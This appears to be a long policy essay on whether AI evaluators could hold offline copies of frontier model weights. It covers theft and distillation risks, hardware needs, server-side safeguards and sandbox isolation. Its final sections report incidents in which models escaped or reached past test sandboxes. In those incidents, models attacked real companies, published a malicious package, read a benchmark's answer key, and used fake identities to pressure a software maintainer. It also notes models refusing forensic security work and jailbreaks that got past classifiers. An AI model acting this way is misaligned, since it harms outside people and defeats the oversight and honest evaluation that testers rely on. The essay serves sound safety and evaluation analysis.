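Still, distillation yields only an imitation, and the imitator has to pay for the training. In April the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Hosting also gives the developer a chance to respond to distillation. RAND recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all users and suspending accounts in severe cases. Someone with the weights could distil the model as much as they liked without being monitored.

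Hosting also depends on knowing who is using the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company restricted it to about 40 organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it the same day. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's evaluation contractors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor.

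Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. The reports describe people using the model, not taking its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access once it knew about them. But when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, the group had been using Mythos regularly since the announcement. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His argument applies to any hosted model with many trusted testers.

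Keeping the weights in-house does even less to protect the know-how behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the organisation's approach to the methods that make models better, and finds that some of them can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Embedded evaluators may well see and hear such details.

### Could an offline copy be harder to steal?

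There is a good case that a secure government laboratory could protect the weights better than a commercial developer. A commercial model has to be available online around the clock, and in 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. RAND's SL5 design keeps weights that are not in production use on a completely isolated network, under heavy guard and with strict limits on what anyone can carry out. A secure government laboratory is already closer to that design than a commercial data centre is. Outsiders could not use a public API to distil a model held there, or log in with a contractor's password. A small group of testers would also need far less outgoing data than millions of customers.

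Isolated networks can still be breached. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the 38 methods of theft it identifies, and it names Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Insiders and suppliers can also get past an air gap.

The bigger difficulty is that the offline copy is usually an extra one. Suppose that in a given year thieves have a 2% chance of taking the weights from the data centre and a 0.5% chance of taking them from the laboratory. If the two risks are independent, adding the laboratory copy raises the total chance of theft from 2% to about 2.5%, even though the laboratory is safer than the data centre. An offline copy reduces the risk only if it replaces a connected one, for example when a developer keeps a new model off its public servers until the tests are over.

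How much risk another copy of the weights adds depends on where it is kept. A copy at one well-guarded government facility might add very little to the developer's existing risk. Copies at a dozen small evaluation companies with ordinary office security would add a great deal, and developers' refusal to give those companies the weights is hard to fault.

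## What hardware and staff would a separate copy need?

If a developer agreed to give an evaluator the weights, the evaluator would still need machines to run them on, and a frontier model doesn't fit on an ordinary server. It runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models use. Many of these are graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Each accelerator has a fixed amount of fast memory, so the evaluator would first have to work out how much of that memory the model needs.

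### The memory arithmetic

Two things take up most of the memory. One is the weights:

Weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers store each parameter (a learned number) in 2 bytes, 1 byte or half a byte (4 bits). The smaller sizes are less precise.

The other is a store of past tokens, which engineers call the KV cache. To write a new token, the model refers back to every earlier token in the conversation. Reprocessing them each time would be slow, so the server keeps two sets of numbers for each one, a "key" and a "value". Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of this store:

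Bytes per past token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Layers are the successive stages of processing in a model. Each layer has several key-value heads, and the head size is how many numbers one head stores for a key or a value. Each conversation has its own store, so the total grows with the length of the conversations and the number running at once.

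Closed developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so this section uses an invented one as its example. It has 2 trillion parameters, stored at 1 byte each. Like Meta's much smaller Llama-3-70B, it has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128.

- The weights take 2 terabytes.
- Each past token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 163,840 bytes, or about 0.16 megabytes.
- A conversation of 200,000 tokens takes about 33 gigabytes, and 50 of them take about 1.6 terabytes.

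The total is about 3.6 terabytes, which requires at least 46 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100, or 13 with 288 gigabytes each, such as its newer B300. Nvidia's chips commonly come in servers of eight, so the evaluator would need six H100 servers or two B300 servers.

Newer designs make the store of past tokens smaller. *FlashOffloading* (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, a recent open-weight model, needs about 95 kilobytes per token at 2 bytes per number. A million-token conversation would still take 97.5 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold.

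### Checking the scale against Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its requirements are public. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them divided among 896 "experts". It uses only 16 experts, and 104 billion parameters in total, for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded.

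At 4 bits per parameter, the weights should take 1.4 terabytes, but the published files take 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model are stored more precisely. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, shows how much this difference matters. Its prices, as of 12 November, are for spare capacity that the provider can take back without notice.

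| Hardware | Total memory | Does Kimi K3 fit? | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | No, it is about 25 GB short | – |
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes, with about 743 GB to spare | $53.92 |
| 16 B200 | 3,072 GB | Yes, with about 1,511 GB to spare | $83.52 |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | Yes, but with only about 3.6 GB per chip for past tokens | $70.40 |

The 2,560 gigabytes in the H100 row leave less room than they appear to, because each chip keeps its own copy of the parts of the model that every token uses. These copies bring the total to about 1,908 gigabytes, and the software takes up more. Dividing the total by the memory of one chip therefore gives the minimum number of chips, and a real installation may need considerably more.

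Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Spheron says this is more than the bare minimum in order to handle long conversations and many simultaneous users, and to leave spare capacity in case of failures. A testing laboratory also needs room for long conversations but has far fewer users.

The invented model is therefore realistic in size. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 scored close to closed models from the same summer, though similar scores do not show that the models are the same size. A closed model several times larger would need roughly proportionally more hardware.

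### Links, power and cooling

No single chip can hold Kimi K3, so the chips have to work on each token together. In one simple way of dividing the model, they exchange results twice in each of its 93 layers, so slow links would leave them idle. The links run inside the cluster and don't need the internet, so they are compatible with an air gap. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind the free serving program vLLM, reports 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 118 on sixteen, so doubling the hardware made a single conversation only slightly faster.

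A server with eight such chips can draw more than 10 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Six servers would need more than 60 kilowatts and cooling to match, which is well beyond what an ordinary office can supply but modest for a data centre.

### Software written for particular chips

Serving software loads the weights, divides the work among the chips and manages the store of past tokens. Much of its speed comes from routines written for a specific generation of chip. Nvidia's B200 and B300, for example, can calculate directly with Kimi K3's 4-bit numbers, while the older H100 must first convert them to 16 bits. Spheron cites an installation on 32 H100s that produced 5.8 tokens per second for a single user, about a twentieth of vLLM's figure for eight GB300s.

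A new model design can also break existing software. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that most assumptions built into a serving program fail somewhere in Kimi K3. LMSYS engineers worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to have SGLang, another free serving program, ready on release day.

A user with two servers of eight H200 chips each described the work left to the customer in a report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. With vLLM, the weights took up 130 gigabytes per chip instead of the expected 98, leaving too little room for conversations of useful length. SGLang worked after the user changed the official recipe's network settings and where the chips kept temporary files. Even then, each chip had room for only 308,608 past tokens. If every chip stores the same tokens, as is normal with this way of dividing the work, the whole system could hold about one and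 a half of the 200,000-token conversations in the worked example.

Closed models may not run on Nvidia chips without more work. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium accelerators. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest Amazon campus in its study of Anthropic's expansion will hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. According to ZenML's *Scaling Frontier AI Models on Google Cloud TPU Infrastructure*, Anthropic wrote its own scheduling software to control how its work is laid out across Google's TPUs, because general-purpose schedulers could not do this well enough. An evaluator would have to buy chips that the developer's software supports, or the developer would have to adapt the software to the evaluator's chips. Either way, the developer would probably have to hand over some of its serving software along with the weights, and it may regard that software as a trade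 secret.

### The engineers, and how a faulty copy misleads

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says that hosting a large model privately has a steep upfront cost, that buying GPUs can take months, and that most security teams lack the specialised staff. The Hugging Face report suggests that a small team can be enough if the recipe is public and the engineer is good. A closed model has no public recipe, and the people who know the software work for the developer, so some of them would have to come to the site or train the evaluator's staff. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours. All of them would count towards the limits that RAND suggests on access to the weights.

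Poor engineering can also spoil a test without anyone noticing. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run an earlier model, Kimi K2, and match the results from Moonshot's own API. On a standard set of requests, the model produced nearly 1,300 valid tool calls through the API but 218 on the engineer's installation. One cause was that vLLM left out a marker that shows where the model's reply begins. After several small formatting fixes, the engineer's figure rose to about 1,000.

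In a test of hacking ability, the uncorrected installation would have made the model look much less dangerous than it was. The research group Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosting companies and calls the choice of host the biggest source of variation in test results, with the largest effect on newer models. Some of the errors it found, such as limits on the number of requests, would not occur on a private cluster, but faulty serving software could cause the same trouble there.

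Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of checks that Moonshot now publishes for companies that host its models. One is a mathematics test with very long answers, which reveals damage from compression and faults in the store of past tokens that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. An evaluator with a copy of a closed model would need to run similar checks before starting the evaluation and compare the results with those from the developer's own servers.

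### Thousands of runs in three days

A chatbot for a small office could run slowly and still be useful, but safety testing comes in large batches with short deadlines. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within about 48 to 72 hours. The runs cover at least two models, the one awaiting release and an older one for comparison.

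The numbers are large partly because agents' results vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 runs on a programming benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run chosen. The problem is worse on hard tasks where agents rarely succeed. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an evaluator who ran only one attempt would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail.

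Each run can also be very long. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in that simulation, and the model was still improving as it approached the limit. This count probably includes the text that the agent loop resends at every step, in which case the model writes only a small part of it. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites figures from an accompanying UK AISI paper for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose best run with 100 million tokens took around 10 hours and cost about $80.

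The cluster in the worked example can handle 50 conversations at a time. To finish 3,000 runs in 60 hours, it would have to complete each one in an hour. If the runs took 10 hours each, it would complete only 300.

The cluster also has to generate tokens quickly enough. If each of the 3,000 runs generates 200,000 tokens, the total is 600 million, and finishing in 60 hours requires about 2,800 tokens per second. Spheron measured 2,073 tokens per second from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor with weights of the same size, on one server with eight B300s handling 64 requests at once. One such server would take about 80 hours, so two could meet the deadline. The sixteen H200s in the Hugging Face report produced 147 tokens per second across 54 requests and would need about 47 days.

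These estimates are rough. The H200 system was still getting faster as the number of requests rose, so it could probably do better, but long conversations would slow it down. Singh explains that a server can read the weights from memory once for all the conversations in a batch, but must read each conversation's past tokens separately. Batching therefore saves less as conversations get longer, and agent tests have some of the longest.

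To run a comparison model as well, the evaluator can either run the two models one after the other, which halves the time for each, or buy a second cluster. Switching need not take long, since the H200 system took 13 minutes to start. If the comparison model comes from another company, the site also needs that company's weights and software.

### Expensive, but not impossible

An evaluator can get the hardware for an offline copy. Customers already run Kimi K3 on their own machines, and a few companies have installed closed models on disconnected government networks. But an evaluator can't buy a closed model's weights, its exact design or the software that runs it, which only the developer can supply.

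Rental prices give a rough idea of the hardware cost. At Spheron's November rates, sixteen B300s would cost $107.84 an hour, or about $945,000 a year, and forty-eight H100s would cost about $925,000 a year. A cluster of 64 B300s, in line with Moonshot's recommendation, would cost about $3.8 million a year. These prices are volatile, and Spheron saw the rate for H100s double in a single afternoon. They are also for machines in someone else's connected data centre. An isolated cluster would cost more because it needs its own building, guards, spare parts and staff.

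The largest waste is idle time. Renting the sixteen B300s for one 72-hour assessment would cost less than $8,000. An evaluator who kept them all year for four such assessments would pay about $236,000 per assessment, and they would be idle 97% of the time.

A government or a large technology company could easily afford a cluster like this. A well-funded evaluation company might manage it with help from a customer, but a university group or a small non-profit probably could not. It would be sensible for several evaluators to take turns using one shared facility, which would also limit the number of places that hold the weights.

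### Smaller and slower copies

An evaluator could save money by compressing the model or by running fewer conversations at once. For the invented 2-trillion-parameter model, the memory formulas give these minimums:

| Set-up | Memory needed | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte per number, 50 conversations | 3.6 TB | 46 | 13 |
| Weights at 4 bits, 50 conversations | 2.6 TB | 33 | 10 |
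| Weights and past tokens at 4 bits, 50 conversations | 1.8 TB | 23 | 7 |
| 1 byte per number, 5 conversations | 2.2 TB | 28 | 8 |
| Weights at 4 bits, 5 conversations | 1.2 TB | 15 | 5 |

Either kind of saving could reduce the hardware from two B300 servers to one, roughly halving the cost, but the model would still not fit on a desktop computer. Compression saves nothing if the developer already serves the model at 4 bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at that precision, so reducing it further would change the model that customers use.

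Compression can make a model worse at the task under test. Singh finds that when simple methods compress the store of past tokens below 4 bits, quality falls increasingly fast. Some systems save memory by discarding past tokens that seem unimportant. Their performance can collapse suddenly on tasks that depend on a detail from much earlier, such as a password that an agent found in its first hour and needs in its ninth.

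Running the model slowly does not in itself change its answers, but it limits how much testing an evaluator can do in the time available. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. According to the study, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. An evaluator with a slow cluster and a fixed deadline would be tempted to set a lower limit.

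Compressing a model and running it on a slow cluster both tend to make it look less capable than it is. If the copy still breaks into the practice server, the full model almost certainly can too. If the copy fails, the evaluator should compare it with the developer's hosted version on harmless tasks of similar length. If the hosted version does noticeably better, the copy's failure is only weak evidence that the full model would fail.

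## What control does a developer lose when a model runs disconnected?

A well-engineered copy on an evaluator's cluster would give much the same answers as the hosted model, but the developer could no longer see the questions or stop the replies. The copy would keep the refusals learned in training, but several other safety measures work only when requests pass through the developer's servers.

### Six controls on the server

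Misuse classifiers act during the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that sometimes make mistakes. Because of this, Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it larger than ever for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

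Logs let the developer find misuse that the classifiers missed, including patterns that show up only across many conversations. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

If the developer finds abuse in the logs, it can ban the account. Each request carries a key that identifies the customer, and the server rejects blocked keys. Banned users can still go elsewhere. Cisco Talos notes that state-sponsored hackers banned from frontier APIs moved to models they could host themselves.

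Rate limits cap how much each account can use in a given period. Developers set them partly for commercial reasons, but the limits also slow down distillation. If the limit were one million tokens a day, someone with one account would need 1,000 days to collect a billion tokens. With 100 accounts it would take 10 days, so the developer also has to detect accounts controlled by the same person or group.

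Finally, the developer loses the ability to replace or withdraw a model. When it hosts the model, it decides which files its servers load, so it can swap a faulty model or classifier for every customer at once, or stop serving the model altogether.

| Control | Can it travel with an offline copy? | Who would operate it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Yes, as an additional model | The site's staff, who could also switch it off |
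| Logs and abuse monitoring | Recording software can, but live monitoring by the developer cannot | The site's security staff, who would see only their own users |
| Account bans | Local logins can | The site's administrator |
| Rate limits | Yes, in the serving software | The site's engineers |
| Replacement of a faulty version | Only if someone carries in new files | The developer supplies the files and the site decides when to install them |
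| Withdrawal | No, only a promise to delete the copy | The site's staff, whom the developer has to trust |

A classifier shipped with the model also goes out of date. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch for reports of new jailbreaks around the clock, and will start deploying countermeasures to the most severe ones as soon as it confirms them. An offline site would get the improved classifier only with the next delivery. The site would also need the weights of Opus 4.8, and the hardware to run them, to reproduce Fable 5's full behaviour.

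This hardly matters for some tests, because the evaluator wants the classifiers off anyway. But an evaluator testing how well the safeguards protect the public needs the current ones, which run on the developer's own service.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic had to withdraw both.

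On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The export-control directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

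The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code demonstrating the exploit.

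Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after almost three weeks, and the company said it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

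The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone within hours, but could not separate one group of users from another. An evaluator who had started a 72-hour test on the ordinary service on 11 June would have lost the model partway through.

With an offline copy, it would have been technically possible to continue the test. The directive covered access by any foreign national, so a British institute with its own copy might still have been legally required to stop, but Anthropic could only have asked it to.

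### Could Anthropic switch off the Pentagon's copy?

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, feared that Anthropic had this kind of control over models that were already installed. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The department had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through its partners' platforms since March 2025.

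The dispute began over the terms of use for Claude. The department wanted them to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from supplying national security systems.

The designation rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department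 it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans.

Anthropic replied that it had no such power. In an April filing it said that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. Its evidence in the California case was more specific:

- An installed model is static. It does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.
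- Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes software that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything.
- Anthropic can't patch a model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one to replace the old one completely, and the cloud providers and the department test the replacement before approving it.
- The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons are terms in a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

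The government did not rebut this evidence. By the time the court ruled on 27 August, the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that it could not trust a hostile company to ensure the integrity of its models. The court rejected this argument and found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

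The argument about trust still has some force for suppliers in general. A developer that can't access an installed model still builds the next one, and could in principle hide something in it. The department tests new models by giving them realistic prompts and examining the replies, which can miss behaviour that is rare or needs a particular trigger. The court saw no evidence that Anthropic would hide anything in a model, and the government did not explain in its record why testing would be inadequate. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a different objection on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, arguing that the court gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

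A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a parallel case under a different statute. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court found that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility and that he had not exceeded his authority. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

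The legal outcome is therefore open, but the technical question is much closer to settled. Anthropic lost control of these models because other organisations operate the servers, and would have done so with or without an air gap. A developer does not always lose control when a partner hosts its model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, customers who used it through the big commercial clouds lost access too.

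### When the developer's control is the problem

Some customers and governments object to depending on the permission of a supplier or its government. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the June directive showed allied countries that the United States can cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen the push for national and open-weight models. A group of British companies including BAE Systems has announced a national model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

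An installed copy of an American model would only partly solve this problem. Its owner could keep using it during a dispute, but would still depend on the developer, and perhaps on US government approval, for the next version. Without updates, the copy would soon fall behind newer models.

Relying on a hosted model is a problem for evaluators mainly when tests take a long time or need repeating. A laboratory that wants to compare this year's model with last year's needs access to both, and a hosted model is available only while the developer serves it. The developer may also change the system without telling users. Cisco Talos complains about frequent behind-the-scenes updates that alter a model's behaviour. An evaluator with its own copy can run the same files a year later and confirm that they have not changed.

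Defenders' more immediate complaint is that safeguards block legitimate security work. After it was attacked in July, Hugging Face asked its main cloud-hosted model to help with the forensic analysis, but the model refused. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, but Talos says the change delayed its response. Talos recommends that security teams keep a fallback model under their own control and use software that detects refusals and reroutes those requests to it. Talos wants each organisation to set its own safeguards instead of having a vendor impose them.

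The same thing happened in public health in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once Anthropic and its partners learned of the problem, they arranged suitable access, and the agency did not need its own copy of the model. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can get the same kind of help through the API. Refusals are therefore a weak reason to demand the weights when a user could negotiate special access instead.

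Keeping a test secret from the developer is harder to negotiate. Under Fable 5's ordinary terms, a test's questions and answers would stay in Anthropic's records for 30 days. A developer that sees a test could train on it, or could fix the specific weakness it exposes and leave similar ones in place. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, targets the behaviour in the Amazon report. That was a sensible response to a known bypass, but repeating Amazon's test now would reveal little about how Fable 5 handles other techniques. A contract can forbid the developer to look at the test material or train on it, but the evaluator would struggle to check that the developer complied.

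### Recall and monitoring as safety measures

Developers say they cannot make safeguards perfect before release, so they need to be able to act afterwards. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, and expects that someone will eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Its strategy is to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to monitor use closely enough to detect successful attacks and shut them down quickly. If Anthropic does not host the model, it cannot monitor use or shut down attacks in this way.

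The June withdrawal is weak evidence for this argument. By Anthropic's account, the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get from other models, and the company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak, though it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. But if someone had found a universal jailbreak, the hosted model could have been withdrawn just as quickly, while nobody could have withdrawn copies that other people already held.

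Losing the developer's monitoring matters less for testing when a small, vetted group has the copy. Developers monitor a public service mainly because it has millions of users they don't know. A laboratory with a dozen vetted testers can record every session, watch its own staff and cut the power if an agent misbehaves. But it can't see attacks on other sites, and its controls wouldn't apply to a stolen copy.

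The developer's monitoring is useful during a hacking test on a practice network if the tasks need not stay secret. The developer's staff know the model well and may notice something the evaluator missed, and they can stop an escaped agent by refusing its next request. If the test uses classified questions, the same monitoring would expose the material the evaluator has to protect.

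## Can the test environment be cut off while the model stays online?

An evaluator can disconnect the environment where an agent's commands run and leave the model online. Many testers already did this before the summer of 2026, with varying strictness. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) made the practice a written rule, and the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to it. Under the rule, cyber tests run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's API. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the evaluator verifies all of this before every evaluation.

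### One permitted connection

Whether the sandbox needs an outside connection depends on where the agent loop runs. In Inspect and METR's Hawk, the loop runs outside the sandbox and only the loop calls the API, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection. Some agent programs have to run inside the sandbox, next to the tools they use, and the sandbox then needs a path to the API. A relay outside the sandbox can take each request, add the API key and forward it only to the API's address. Running the loop outside is safer because a relay is one more piece of software an agent could attack.

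Both layouts work best with denial by default, where the network blocks everything that nobody has expressly allowed. The main advantage is that a forgotten setting leaves the agent offline and visibly breaks the test, whereas in a network that is open by default, the same mistake leaves the agent online and the test appears to work normally.

At Hawk's "standard" level of strictness, each task's definition controls whether its sandbox gets internet access. At the "strict" level, the settings for the whole batch of tests control access, and Hawk won't run a task that requires more than they allow, so a mistake in one task file can't open the network. On its usual platform, Hawk also blocks the internal addresses from which a cloud machine can obtain credentials, whatever the task's settings. METR warns that these guarantees do not carry over to other sandbox software, such as plain Docker,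 so a team that moves its tests has to check the isolation again.

Keeping keys out of the sandbox stops an agent from calling the model without going through the agent loop, where the evaluator records and limits its work. Hawk rejects any test configuration that contains an API key. Even its trusted runner doesn't hold the developer's key. The runner sends requests through a gateway with a short-lived login, which a thief could use only briefly, whereas a stolen key would work until someone cancelled it.

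Many tests also let the sandbox reach a few named hosts, usually to install software. A list of allowed hosts can easily permit more than its author intended. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi by the US firm Frontier Security, using benchmark software from UK AISI. The firm's list was meant for package maintenance but also allowed access to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model copied the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key instead of solving the task, so the result did not measure its ability. The sandbox blocked most of the web, and the report describes no attack on anyone outside.

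### Checking the boundary before a run

The simplest check is to start the sandbox exactly as the test will and try to reach several outside addresses from inside it, both by domain name and by IP address. Software can do this automatically before every run. The check will find a connection that someone left open, but not a flaw in a service that the sandbox is supposed to reach.

Anthropic wants its partners to look for such flaws using the model they are about to test. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the exercise closely. It runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a model that misses a flaw in ten attempts may find it in the next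 thousand. A report of no flaws is weaker evidence than a report of one, because the model may not have tried hard or reported honestly.

Partners should also confirm that each challenge can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If such a claim turns out to be false, the model has reason to doubt everything else it was told about the environment.

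### What went wrong in 2026

Each of these rules answers a failure that came to light in July and August.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The sandboxes could install software only through a package service on OpenAI's own network, which fetched packages from public sources. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had got out through this service and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the models used previously unknown flaws in the service. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that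 had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs, among which the company found three incidents in six runs. All of them involved test environments built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what it calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. No model had to break out of anything:

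- In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
- In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

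The search had missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

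The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair about detection, since Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

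Other developers' models had used the same open connection. OpenAI (2026) said its models, too, had attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name, and The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that Meta's models reached outside systems. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the problem was how the environments were connected, not just an unlucky choice of company name.

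Irregular says these incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. But a pre-release test involves many runs, and at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 3,000 has a 26% chance of at least one incident.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models open internet access in its tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two practice networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

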